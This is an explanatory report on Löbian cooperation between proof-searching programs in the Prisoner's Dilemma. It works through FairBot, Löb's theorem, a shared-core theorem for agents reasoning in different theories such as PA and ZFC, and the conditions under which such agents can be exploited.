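# Löbian cooperation between agents with different proof systems and proof-length limits

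## What is Löbian cooperation, and which choices does it leave to the designer?

Löbian cooperation is a way for two computer programs to cooperate in a game where, on the usual analysis, neither has a reason to. Each program reads the other's source code, searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. The name comes from the logician Martin Löb, whose 1955 theorem guarantees that two such programs find these proofs, at least when both use the same axioms. The approach is appealing largely because the programs' designers need to agree on very little beforehand. It is harder to say exactly how little, because designers who have never spoken may well choose different axioms or different limits on proof length.

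### The game, and a program that looks for copies of itself

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs to a player are these:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Two players who act on this in a single round both defect and get 1 point each, although both would prefer the 2 points each would get if they both cooperated.

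In the program version of the game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code and returns C or D, and the two outputs determine the payoffs. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could earn more by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz (2004) proved in *Program Equilibrium* that the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both sides cooperate.

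The short program behind that result cooperates if the opponent's text is the same as its own and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit it get 2 each, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1, because it defects. R. Preston McAfee (in 1984) and J. V. Howard (in 1988) had already described the same program, which later authors call CliqueBot. CliqueBot is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

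Its weakness is that it compares texts. Suppose a second designer copies the program and changes one comment. Comments don't affect what a program does, so the two programs follow the same rule. But each finds that the other's text differs from its own and defects, so both players get 1. The two original inventors' programs would also have defected against each other, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the language of recursion theory. A designer can add a list of other acceptable texts, but then somebody has to foresee every program worth cooperating with, which is the prior coordination one hoped to avoid.

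A better program would respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. If two programs each try to do this by running the other and copying its move, they never finish, because each simulation starts another. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a fix in which each program has a small probability of acting without simulating the opponent, so the chain of simulations eventually stops. In Löbian cooperation, instead of running the opponent, each program tries to prove what the opponent will do. Understanding this approach requires knowing what a proof system can prove about itself.

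### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

A *theory*, or formal system, is a set of axioms and rules in which a machine can check proofs. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which consists of the principle of induction and basic axioms for adding and multiplying natural numbers. We can code any text as a number, so some sentences of PA amount to sentences about programs, such as "Program X returns C when given the text of Y." If X does return C, then PA proves the sentence, because we can turn the step-by-step record of the run into a proof.

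Proofs are texts too, so the same coding gives sentences about proofs. "PA ⊢ p" is a claim, made from outside PA, that PA has a proof of p. "□p" is a sentence of arithmetic, which PA can use inside its own proofs, and it means that some number codes a PA proof of p. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ means that PA is *consistent*, that is, proves no contradiction. A theory is *sound* if every statement of arithmetic it proves is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency.

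By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). PA therefore does not prove ¬□⊥, if it is consistent. This limits what PA can prove about programs such as DefectBot, which always defects. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that *PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates*. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so to prove that no such proof exists, PA would have to prove its own consistency.

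One can add the missing statement, that PA is consistent, as a new axiom. The resulting theory, PA+1, cannot prove its own consistency either, so one can repeat the step indefinitely. PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) adds to PA+n the axiom that PA+n is consistent, written ¬□…□⊥ with n+1 boxes. For example, PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥, so the statement that PA+1 is consistent is ¬□□⊥. Unlike PA, PA+1 proves that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this difference essential in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and it matters a good deal for programs more cautious than the ones below.

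Löb isolated three things that PA can do with the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives these *derivability conditions* as follows:

1. If PA ⊢ p, then PA ⊢ □p. A proof is a finite object, and PA can verify that it is one.
2. PA ⊢ □(p → q) → (□p → □q). PA can verify that a proof of "if p then q" and a proof of p combine into a proof of q.
3. PA ⊢ □p → □□p. PA can verify that its own proofs are always checkable in the sense of condition 1.

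The principle □p → p is not on the list. Anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true, but PA does not prove every instance of the principle. When p is ⊥, for example, the principle states that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem states exactly which instances PA proves.

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □p → p, then PA ⊢ p.

So PA proves "if p is provable, then p" only when it also proves p. The proof also needs the diagonal lemma, which lets a sentence refer to its own code number. The lemma gives us a sentence q that PA proves equivalent to "if q is provable, then p".

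Suppose that q is provable. Since q is equivalent to "if q is provable, then p", there is a proof of that statement too. There is also a proof that q is provable, because PA can check the proof of q. Together, these give a proof of p, and by the theorem's hypothesis, if p is provable then p holds. All this reasoning takes place inside PA, so PA proves "if q is provable, then p", and therefore proves q. Since q is then provable, p follows.

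In symbols, with the reason for each line in brackets:

1. PA ⊢ q ↔ (□q → p) (diagonal lemma)
2. PA ⊢ □(q → (□q → p)) (line 1, condition 1)
3. PA ⊢ □q → □(□q → p) (line 2, condition 2)
4. PA ⊢ □q → (□□q → □p) (line 3, condition 2)
5. PA ⊢ □q → □□q (condition 3)
6. PA ⊢ □q → □p (lines 4 and 5)
7. PA ⊢ □p → p (the hypothesis)
8. PA ⊢ □q → p (lines 6 and 7)
9. PA ⊢ q (lines 1 and 8)
10. PA ⊢ □q (line 9, condition 1)
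11. PA ⊢ p (lines 8 and 10)

Setting p to ⊥ gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves a contradiction. The proof of the general theorem works for any theory whose box satisfies the three conditions.

Logicians usually read Löb's theorem as a limit on how far a theory can prove its own soundness, but programmers can also use it constructively. If PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p, and when p is a sentence about a program, the programmer can write the program so that PA proves □p → p. Vladimir Slepnev illustrated this with a puzzle in a 2010 blog post, *AI cooperation in practice*. A program searches a vast range of proofs for one that shows that the program itself returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 0 otherwise. What does the program return?

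The program returns 1, provided the search goes far enough. From the source code, PA can prove that *if* there is a proof that the program returns 1, *then* it returns 1. By Löb's theorem, PA can therefore prove that the program returns 1. Several readers answered 0, reasoning that the program must find out whether it returns 1 before it can find out whether it returns 1, and so on without end. Another reader worried that the same argument would prove that the program returns 2, but line 7 is missing in that case, because nothing in the source code makes the program return 2 when it finds a proof that it does.

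### FairBot and why it does not wait forever

Given the source code of an opponent X, FairBot searches for a PA proof of "X returns C against FairBot". It cooperates (returns C) if there is such a proof and defects (returns D) if there is none. FairBot has to refer to its own source code, which it can do with a standard programming trick called a quine. If no proof exists, an unlimited search would never end, so LaVictoire and colleagues let their programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves a given sentence. A FairBot that can actually run has to stop searching at some proof length.

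FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA is sound, because it cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and a sound theory proves no falsehoods. It therefore defects against DefectBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 when defecting would have earned 3.

When FairBot meets FairBot, the outcome is much less clear at first sight. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates, which looks like the endless loop of the two simulating programs. The description of the programs also doesn't seem to settle the outcome. Both could cooperate because each has a proof about the other, but it seems equally consistent for both to defect because neither has a proof.

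Comparing proof search to simulation is misleading. A program that simulates its opponent has to wait for the opponent to finish, but two programs can search for proofs about each other without either one waiting. Each program only goes through finite texts and checks them line by line. A finite text can establish the outcome of a very long search without carrying the search out, much as a short proof can cover infinitely many numbers. Whether the searches succeed therefore depends only on whether a suitable proof exists.

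When both programs have the same text, a short proof shows that they cooperate. Let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves □p → p from the source code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves p. Barasz and colleagues call it a tidy logical accident that the two players are the same here, and they give a second proof, the "real version", for two separate implementations, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. The second proof is more useful for understanding what happens when the programs differ.

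Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". FairBot₂ cooperates if PA proves A, and FairBot₁ cooperates if PA proves B. PA can verify both facts from the source codes:

1. PA ⊢ (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A) (from the two source codes)
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) (line 1)
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) (conditions 1 and 2)
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) (lines 2 and 3)
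5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B (Löb's theorem)

Barasz and colleagues mark line 3 as a tautology, but it depends on the properties of □ as well as on propositional logic. PA proves (A ∧ B) → A by propositional logic. It then proves □((A ∧ B) → A) by condition 1, and □(A ∧ B) → □A by condition 2. The same steps starting from (A ∧ B) → B give the other half.

PA proves "A and B" (line 5), so it also proves A and B separately. FairBot₁ searches for a proof of B and finds one, and FairBot₂ searches for a proof of A and finds one, so both cooperate and get 2 each. This last step doesn't assume that PA is sound, because the programs respond to the existence of the proofs, whether or not one trusts them. Soundness protects FairBot against *other* opponents.

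The result is also a program equilibrium, because no program can do better against FairBot than another FairBot does. If FairBot cooperates with a program, that program must also cooperate, so it earns 2. If FairBot defects, the program earns at most 1.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection looked just as possible. Barasz and colleagues attribute this to the positive criterion for action, meaning that FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. We can test this explanation on a mirror image of FairBot, derived here, which defects exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise. Let A now be the sentence that the first of two such programs *defects* against the second, and B the sentence that the second defects against the first. Line 1 holds as before, the remaining lines follow unchanged, and PA proves that both defect.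 The mirror image therefore gets only 1 against its own kind, even though it cooperates by default and so looks more generous than FairBot.

The same-theory result is due to Slepnev. In the 2010 post, Slepnev gave a tentative proof and asked readers to check it. LaVictoire and colleagues date the unpublished draft containing the theorem to 2012. Barasz and colleagues, who began their project at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in April 2013, printed the proof with Slepnev's permission and built a general theory of such programs around it.

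### What two designers could still do differently

Suppose two designers each write a FairBot without consulting each other. Each must choose at least five settings: the programming language, how proofs are coded as numbers, the order in which the program checks proofs, the proof length at which it stops searching, and the theory in which it reasons. CliqueBot fails to cooperate if any of these differs, because any difference changes the program's text. For FairBot, some differences are more likely to prevent cooperation than others.

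A difference in programming language does little to prevent cooperation. The proof above uses the source codes only in line 1, so it works for any two programs for which PA can prove that line. As LaVictoire and colleagues note, a FairBot written in BASIC cooperates with a FairBot specified in recursion theory, whereas the CliqueBots of Howard and McAfee would not have cooperated across that difference. In a later draft, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, Slepnev likewise required that coding style and comments should not matter.

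Line 1 also requires that PA can prove what the code does, not only that the code does it. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs, WaitFairBot, whose simplest member cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates and PA is consistent. Since PA is consistent, this program follows FairBot's rule, but an argument derived here shows that it and FairBot defect against each other. A PA proof that the program cooperates would yield a PA proof that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So FairBot finds no proof and defects. Because PA is sound, it then has no proof that FairBot cooperates, and the other program defects too. Two designers who both add harmless-looking safety checks to FairBot could cause mutual defection this way without noticing.

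The coding of proofs is a similar case. Write □ for "there is a PA proof" in the coding of FairBot₁ and □′ for the same in the coding of FairBot₂. From the source codes, PA proves □′A → B and □B → A. Proofs in one ordinary coding can be mechanically translated into any other, and PA can verify that the translation works, so PA proves □A → □′A. Hence PA proves □A → B, as line 1 requires, and the rest of the proof still works. At the end, FairBot₂ finds the translated proof of A. (This derivation is also original to this report.) The codings are assumed to be ordinary because some unusual definitions of a PA proof, such as one by Solomon Feferman, yield exactly the theorems of PA although PA cannot verify that they do. A designer who used one would lose the translation step, but is unlikely to pick one by accident.

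An unlimited FairBot looks for a proof of one particular sentence, so the order of its search makes no difference as long as it eventually reaches every proof. Order also makes no difference to a program that checks all proofs up to a fixed length. Order matters if the designer limits the running time instead, because a program that leaves the short proofs until last may run out of time before it reaches the one it needs.

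The remaining choices are the length limit and the theory. Unlike the other settings, they determine which proofs a program can find. According to Levine, two copies of a FairBot with a length limit cooperate once the limit is large enough, but two designers need not choose the same limit. If they choose different theories, the two boxes in line 1 no longer mean the same thing, while Löb's theorem as stated above concerns a single box. Slepnev's 2010 post had already left both settings open. It followed the puzzle about one program with a harder one about two, in which each looks for a proof that both return the same value, and the second program works "possibly with a different proof system and different length limit". Slepnev guessed that they would cooperate.

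## Do two FairBots cooperate when they reason in different theories?

Suppose that one designer's FairBot searches for proofs in PA, while the other's searches in ZFC, the set theory that most mathematicians accept as a foundation for their subject. Call these programs FairBot *over* PA and FairBot *over* ZFC. ZFC is much stronger than PA and proves, for example, that PA is consistent. The FairBot over ZFC acts on what ZFC proves, and PA cannot prove everything that ZFC can. So one might expect the FairBot over PA to find no proof that its opponent cooperates, and to defect. The FairBot over ZFC would then find no proof of cooperation either, because its opponent would not in fact cooperate, and both players would get 1.

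The two programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues remark, without proof, that two FairBots don't need the same theory. It is enough that some third theory, the *shared core*, satisfies Löb's theorem, that both programs' theories prove everything the core proves, and that the core can prove that they do. The proof below was derived for this report.

### The shared-core theorem

FairBot₁ searches for proofs in a theory T₁, and FairBot₂ searches for proofs in a theory T₂. We write □₁p for "T₁ proves p", □₂p for "T₂ proves p", and □ᵣp for "R proves p", where R is the shared core. As before, A is the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B is the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". FairBot₁ looks for a T₁ proof of B, and FairBot₂ looks for a T₂ proof of A.

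**Shared-core theorem.** If T₁ and T₂ have a shared core R, then FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ cooperate with each other.

1. R ⊢ □₁B → A, and R ⊢ □₂A → B (R can read the two source codes)
2. R ⊢ □ᵣ(A ∧ B) → (□ᵣA ∧ □ᵣB) (conditions 1 and 2, for R)
3. R ⊢ □ᵣB → □₁B, and R ⊢ □ᵣA → □₂A (R verifies that T₁ and T₂ contain it)
4. R ⊢ □ᵣ(A ∧ B) → (□₁B ∧ □₂A) (lines 2 and 3)
5. R ⊢ □ᵣ(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) (lines 1 and 4)
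6. R ⊢ A ∧ B (Löb's theorem, for R)
7. T₁ ⊢ B, and T₂ ⊢ A (line 6, because T₁ and T₂ do contain R)

By line 7, each program finds the proof it is looking for, so both cooperate and each player gets 2.

The proof differs from the same-theory proof mainly in line 3. The same-theory proof used one box for both programs and for Löb's theorem. Here Löb's theorem concerns proofs in R, while the programs respond to proofs in T₁ and T₂, and line 3 connects the two. Logicians call this principle *monotonicity* when one theory extends another (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2026, *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics*). The theorem needs only two instances of it, one for A and one for B.

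Line 7 assumes that T₁ and T₂ contain R, and line 3 assumes that R proves this containment. If R is sound, line 3's assumption makes line 7's unnecessary here. R proves A and therefore proves □ᵣA, so by line 3 it proves □₂A. Because a sound R proves only truths, T₂ proves A, and by the same argument T₁ proves B. Without soundness, the proof must assume the containment separately.

Like the same-theory proof, this one does not assume that the theories are sound, or even consistent. Whether it is wise to act on proofs in a given theory is a separate question that depends on the opponent.

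Applying the theorem requires finding a core. If one theory is PA plus axiom a and the other is PA plus axiom b, then PA plus the single axiom "a or b" is a core. A proof by cases shows that it proves every sentence both theories prove. The converse also holds, so its theorems are exactly those the two theories have in common. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a blog post about groups of cooperating programs, uses this construction for three theories that each add finitely many axioms to PA. In the discussion below the post, a reader extends it to theories with infinitely many extra axioms.

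A core doesn't have to contain everything the two theories share. PA usually works, and so does a much weaker theory such as Elementary Arithmetic, a fragment of PA with restricted induction and an axiom for exponentiation. Some pairs of theories have no usable core, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### Three pairs of theories

**PA and ZFC.** The core is PA. The sentences of ZFC are about sets, so "ZFC proves A" here means that ZFC proves the usual translation of A, in which certain sets stand for the natural numbers. PA trivially contains itself, so it remains to show that ZFC contains PA. ZFC proves the translation of every axiom of PA, including every instance of induction. These proofs all follow one pattern, and PA can verify that the pattern works. PA therefore proves that any PA proof can be turned into a ZFC proof, as line 3 requires.

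It follows from the theorem that PA proves both A and B. In particular, PA proves that the FairBot over ZFC cooperates, a prediction that had seemed impossible. One ZFC proof of one sentence is enough to make this FairBot cooperate, and PA can show that this proof exists without determining everything else ZFC proves.

**PA and PA+1.** The core is again PA. PA+1 proves a sentence p exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then p". We can therefore describe both programs with the ordinary box for PA. Let FairBot₁ be the one over PA and FairBot₂ the one over PA+1:

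- A ↔ □B
- B ↔ □(¬□⊥ → A)

Line 3 now requires PA to prove □A → □(¬□⊥ → A). PA can prove this because A implies "if PA is consistent, then A" by propositional logic alone. The other half is just □B → □B. So PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and by Löb's theorem it proves A ∧ B. The argument never uses FairBot₂'s additional axiom.

Barasz and colleagues give PA+¬Con(PA) and PA+1 as an example of incompatible theories. PA+¬Con(PA) adds to PA the axiom □⊥, which states that PA proves a contradiction. PA+1 adds the opposite axiom. Any theory that contained both would be inconsistent, so neither designer could add the other's theory to their own.

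PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is. If PA and □⊥ together proved a contradiction, PA would prove ¬□⊥, which states PA's own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out. But PA+¬Con(PA) is not sound, because its extra axiom is false.

By the recipe above, the theorems common to the two theories are those of PA plus "PA is inconsistent or PA is consistent". That axiom is a tautology and adds nothing, so the common part is exactly PA. If FairBot₁ uses PA+¬Con(PA) and FairBot₂ uses PA+1, then PA can prove the following from the source codes:

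- A ↔ □(□⊥ → B)
- B ↔ □(¬□⊥ → A)

Suppose PA proves A ∧ B. Then it proves B, and therefore "if PA is inconsistent, then B", so FairBot₁ cooperates. It also proves A, and therefore "if PA is consistent, then A", so FairBot₂ cooperates. This reasoning takes place in PA, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and Löb's theorem gives A ∧ B. The two theories make opposite assumptions about whether PA is consistent, but this doesn't affect the proofs the programs need.

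The argument also works for more than two programs. Suppose each agent cooperates when its own theory proves E, the sentence "everybody cooperates". A proof of E in a shared core gives a proof of E in every agent's theory, so the core proves □ᵣE → E. By Löb's theorem, the core then proves E.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* shows that three agents with different extensions of PA cooperate under a slightly different rule. Let E be the statement that all three agents cooperate, and let J be the statement that all three theories prove E. Each agent cooperates if its theory proves "if J, then E". E implies this conditional, so if all three theories prove E, they also prove the conditional. All three agents then cooperate, so E holds. This reasoning proves "if J, then E", and all three theories can carry it out, so all three agents cooperate. The argument rests on a lemma by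 James Payor and uses only the first two derivability conditions. By the post's count, it takes about six lines, compared with about eighteen for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

### Why a weak theory can predict a strong one

A FairBot that reasons in ZFC cooperates if a certain ZFC proof exists. Checking whether a given text is a proof in ZFC is mechanical, and it can be done in PA without proving that the axioms of ZFC are true. So, contrary to the original worry, one can predict this FairBot without being able to follow its reasoning.

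The technical name for this ability is Σ₁-completeness. A *Σ₁ sentence* states, in effect, that some mechanical search succeeds, for instance that somewhere among all texts there is a ZFC proof of A. If such a sentence is true, then PA proves it, by exhibiting what the search finds and checking it. Even Elementary Arithmetic has this property and can prove that it has it. Becker (2025), in *Non-Wellfounded and Labelled Sequent Calculi for Bimodal Provability Logics*, gives the consequence for two theories as a pair of axioms. In the notation used here, they are:

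- □₁p → □₂□₁p
- □₂p → □₁□₂p

If one theory proves a statement p, the other can prove that the first proves p. The axioms that express this belong to a logic called CS, named after Tim Carlson and Craig Smoryński, which holds for any two theories of the kind Becker considers. The second theory may not prove p itself. For example, PA proves that ZFC proves "PA is consistent", but PA does not prove that PA is consistent.

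These axioms give a second proof of cooperation, also derived here, that shows more directly where the worry is mistaken. It assumes that both theories contain basic arithmetic, that T₂ can prove that T₁ does, and that each theory can prove what the agents' source codes are.

1. T₂ ⊢ □₂A → □₁□₂A (T₁ can confirm T₂'s proofs)
2. T₂ ⊢ □₁□₂A → □₁B (T₁ proves □₂A → B from FairBot₂'s code)
3. T₂ ⊢ □₁B → A (FairBot₁'s code)
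4. T₂ ⊢ □₂A → A (lines 1 to 3)
5. T₂ ⊢ A (Löb's theorem, for T₂)

So FairBot₂ finds a proof of A and cooperates. That proof is finite, so T₁ can check it and prove □₂A. T₁ then proves B from FairBot₂'s code, and FairBot₁ cooperates as well.

Suppose T₁ is PA and T₂ is ZFC. Löbian reasoning in ZFC gives a proof that the FairBot over PA cooperates. PA then only has to prove that this text is a correct ZFC proof, and that the FairBot over ZFC will cooperate because of it. We could also swap the roles and do the Löbian reasoning in PA. Either way, the two theories need to share only the basic arithmetic used to check proofs.

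A general lemma of Sierra Miranda and Studer points to the same outcome. Combining the two programs' rules gives A ↔ □₁□₂A, which means that FairBot₁ cooperates exactly when T₁ proves that T₂ proves that FairBot₁ cooperates. The lemma solves equations of this form by replacing the inner A with a trivial truth, such as 0 = 0. The solution is "T₁ proves that T₂ proves that 0 = 0", which is plainly true. The lemma by itself only produces *a* solution, whereas the five lines above show that A itself is provable.

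The worry would be justified if FairBot had to prove that its opponent's search *fails*. An unlimited search that fails leaves nothing to check, whereas a successful one produces a proof that anyone can check. If PA proved that ZFC has no proof of some particular sentence, it would also prove that ZFC is consistent, which it cannot do if ZFC is consistent. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing three statements: that a sentence has no proof, that its negation has a proof, and that the theory proves that the sentence has no proof. Even for limited searches in a sound theory, the first does not generally imply the second.

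The difference between theories matters for some programs. A comment on the blog post *Yet More Modal Combat* considers a program that cooperates only if the opponent cooperates "but not obviously", meaning that a theory W doesn't prove that the opponent cooperates. FairBot over T cooperates only if T proves that this program cooperates, which requires T to prove that W fails to prove something. The two can therefore cooperate only if T proves that W is consistent. PrudentBot has a related difficulty, because it also has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

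FairBots over different theories cooperate with each other, but this doesn't make them interchangeable. In the discussion of *Is there only one FairBot?*, a commenter lists FairBot over PA+1 among the programs that are not equivalent to FairBot over PA. An example derived here shows how they can differ. The simplest WaitFairBot cooperates if PA is consistent and PA proves that the opponent cooperates. FairBot over PA and WaitFairBot defect against each other, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. FairBot over PA+1 and WaitFairBot cooperate, because PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom. Let F be the sentence "FairBot over PA+1 cooperates with WaitFairBot". If PA proves F, then PA also proves that it proves F. PA+1 therefore proves that WaitFairBot cooperates, so F holds. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □F → F. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F, so both programs cooperate.

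### Can an odd theory get its owner exploited?

So far a false axiom has done no harm. The FairBot over PA+¬Con(PA) cooperated with the FairBot over PA+1 and got 2. It also defects against DefectBot, because its theory is consistent and therefore doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. But consider the following opponent, derived here:

*Cooperate if and only if PA proves a contradiction.*

This program ignores its opponent. PA is consistent, so the program defects. But PA+¬Con(PA) has "PA proves a contradiction" as an axiom, so it proves in one step that the program cooperates. The FairBot over PA+¬Con(PA) finds this proof and cooperates, getting 0 while its opponent gets 3. So FairBot can be exploited even if its theory is consistent, in the setting of Barasz and colleagues, where an agent is a formula of arithmetic and cooperates if the formula is true.

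The opponent can be less contrived. PA+¬Con(PA) proves that PA is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA+¬Con(PA) proves "PA proves s" for every sentence s. Its FairBot therefore cooperates with every program of the form "cooperate if and only if PA proves s". This is harmless against FairBot over PA, whose proof search succeeds, but an opponent whose search fails will exploit it. For example, suppose the opponent cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other player *defects*. The FairBot over PA+¬Con(PA) cooperates with this program, and PA can verify that it does. Because PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that the FairBot defects, so the opponent defects and gets 3.

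The two incompatible FairBots above cooperate, but they are therefore not a program equilibrium in this setting. The player who submitted the FairBot over PA+1 could replace it with one of these exploiting programs and get 3 instead of 2. The shared-core theorem determines what two given FairBots do against each other, but it does not show that either is safe to submit.

The exploit depends on an opponent that would never return a move if it were run as an ordinary program. A program for "cooperate if and only if PA proves a contradiction" would search for a contradiction in PA, never find one, and run forever. The opponent defects only because an oracle determines that the search will fail, or because the rules count a program that never stops as having defected.

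If an opponent always halts, T's consistency is enough to ensure that FairBot over T defects when the opponent defects. The argument, derived here, is as follows. Suppose that an opponent X halts against FairBot over T and returns D. T contains basic arithmetic, so, like PA, it proves "X returns D" from the record of the run. T also proves that a program returns only one value, so it proves that X does not return C. If T also proved "X returns C", it would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, FairBot finds no proof that X cooperates, and it defects.

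This protects even the FairBot over PA+¬Con(PA). If the exploiting program instead checks all PA proofs up to a million characters, cooperates if it finds a contradiction, and otherwise defects, then it always halts. PA+¬Con(PA) can prove, by checking the same finite list, that none of these proofs reaches a contradiction, so it proves that the program defects. The false axiom implies only that some PA proof of a contradiction exists. For each particular text, the theory proves that the text is not such a proof. These statements cannot all be true of the ordinary natural numbers, but no finite proof derives a contradiction from them, so the theory remains consistent.

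Duclaux and colleagues study programs that always halt against one another, and assume that the programs' common proof system is sound. They use soundness to derive that a FairBot with a limited search is unexploitable. By the argument above, consistency would be enough for that result, and it would also restore the equilibrium in the incompatible pair if players could submit only programs that halt.

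A FairBot that reasons in an inconsistent theory has no protection against defectors. The theory proves every sentence, including "X cooperates" for every opponent X, so with unlimited search the FairBot always cooperates. It behaves exactly like CooperateBot, and DefectBot gets 3 against it. The shared-core theorem still holds, so if a shared core proves that the inconsistent theory proves everything in the core, the other FairBot finds its proof and cooperates too, just as it would with CooperateBot.

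Levine's requirement for FairBot over PA covers all these cases. It is that PA proves only true facts about the outputs of the programs in question. How strong this requirement is for a given theory depends on which programs FairBot might face. The table below, derived for this report, gives the exact condition on a theory T for three kinds of opponent, assuming that T contains basic arithmetic.

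| Opponents that may turn up | FairBot over T is unexploitable exactly when | Opponent that exploits it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that always halt | T is consistent | DefectBot |
| Programs that may run forever, which counts as defecting | T proves no false Σ₁ sentence | "Search for what the false sentence says exists, and cooperate on finding it" |
| Any rule that arithmetic can express | T proves no false sentence of arithmetic | "Cooperate if and only if the false sentence is true" |

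In the second row, "X returns C" is a Σ₁ sentence, because it says that a run of X eventually ends in C. A theory is *Σ₁-sound* if it proves only true Σ₁ sentences, so a Σ₁-sound theory never proves "X returns C" for a program that doesn't cooperate. Becker assumes Σ₁-soundness throughout and names PA, ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and PA+Con(PA), which is PA+1, among the standard theories that his framework covers. The framework doesn't cover PA+¬Con(PA), because the axiom □⊥ is a false Σ₁ sentence.

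A designer who chooses an unsound theory risks having their FairBot exploited. A FairBot over a sound theory can't be exploited, whatever theory its opponent uses, because it cooperates only if its own theory proves that the opponent cooperates. A designer who distrusts the stronger axioms of ZFC can therefore build a FairBot over PA, and it will still cooperate with a FairBot over ZFC. But it will lose some other partners, such as WaitFairBot, because PA cannot prove that they cooperate.

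## When do two proof systems share too little for the argument to work?

PA served as the shared core for the FairBots over PA and ZFC, but the proof used only a small part of PA's strength. Some theories are too weak to contain PA, and some agents accept proofs that use rules PA's own rules cannot match. The shared-core theorem doesn't cover all of these cases, although the agents often cooperate even in the cases it doesn't cover.

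### How weak can the core be?

Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has a handful of axioms about adding and multiplying and no induction. According to *Finding the limit of incompleteness I* (2019), it doesn't even prove that addition is associative. But Q proves every true Σ₁ sentence (Assadi and Salehi, *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences*, 2020). So if Q proves p, Q proves that it proves p, which is the first derivability condition.

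The other two conditions are harder for a weak theory to prove, because they are about all proofs. To prove condition 2, for example, a theory has to prove that any two proofs can be joined into one. Samuel Buss's theory S¹₂, designed for reasoning about fast (polynomial-time) computations, is strong enough. *The interpretability logic of all reasonable arithmetical theories* (2020) says it is well known that S¹₂ proves the principles of Löb's logic. Elementary Arithmetic (EA) is stronger than S¹₂ and proves them too, so either theory can serve as a core.

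A core can be even weaker, because the shared-core proof uses only conditions 1 and 2 and Löb's theorem. Condition 3 is needed only for the usual proof of Löb's theorem. Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, considers PA⁻, a theory of the basic algebra of the natural numbers without induction. With a suitable coding of proofs, PA⁻ satisfies conditions 1 and 2, and Löb's theorem holds for it by a different argument. PA⁻ therefore qualifies as a core whenever it can prove that the agents' theories contain it.

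Even two FairBots over Q cooperate. The proof, derived here, uses a result of Pavel Pudlák. One theory *interprets* another if it proves a translation of the other's axioms. The translation may cover only some of the interpreting theory's objects. Pudlák showed that Q interprets S¹₂ using a translation that covers only an initial stretch of the numbers, called a cut. The cut contains every natural number, but Q lacks the induction to prove this. Let A and B again be the sentences that the first and second FairBot cooperate, and write □_Q for "Q proves".

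As in the second proof of cooperation above, if Q proves A, then Q also proves that it does, and so proves B from FairBot₂'s code, which makes FairBot₁ cooperate. This reasoning can be formalized in S¹₂, so S¹₂ ⊢ □_Q A → A. Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to this conditional, because S¹₂ proves it while the box refers to Q. We can instead add ¬A to Q as an axiom. ¬A means that no number codes a Q proof of B, so no number in the cut does either. The theorems of S¹₂ hold in the cut, so by the conditional no number in the cut codes a Q proof of A. If Q has no proof of A, then Q+¬A is consistent. Q+¬A therefore interprets S¹₂ together with the statement that Q+¬A is consistent. By the version of Gödel's second theorem that Visser prefers, any theory that does this is inconsistent, so Q proves A. By symmetry Q proves B, and both programs cooperate.

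Georg Kreisel objected to results of this kind, arguing that the usual consistency sentence does not really express consistency in a theory as weak as Q, because Q cannot prove simple facts about proofs. Visser replies that the sentence can keep the meaning it has for the ordinary natural numbers, regardless of what Q proves about it. The dispute does not affect what the FairBots do, since they respond only to whether a Q proof exists.

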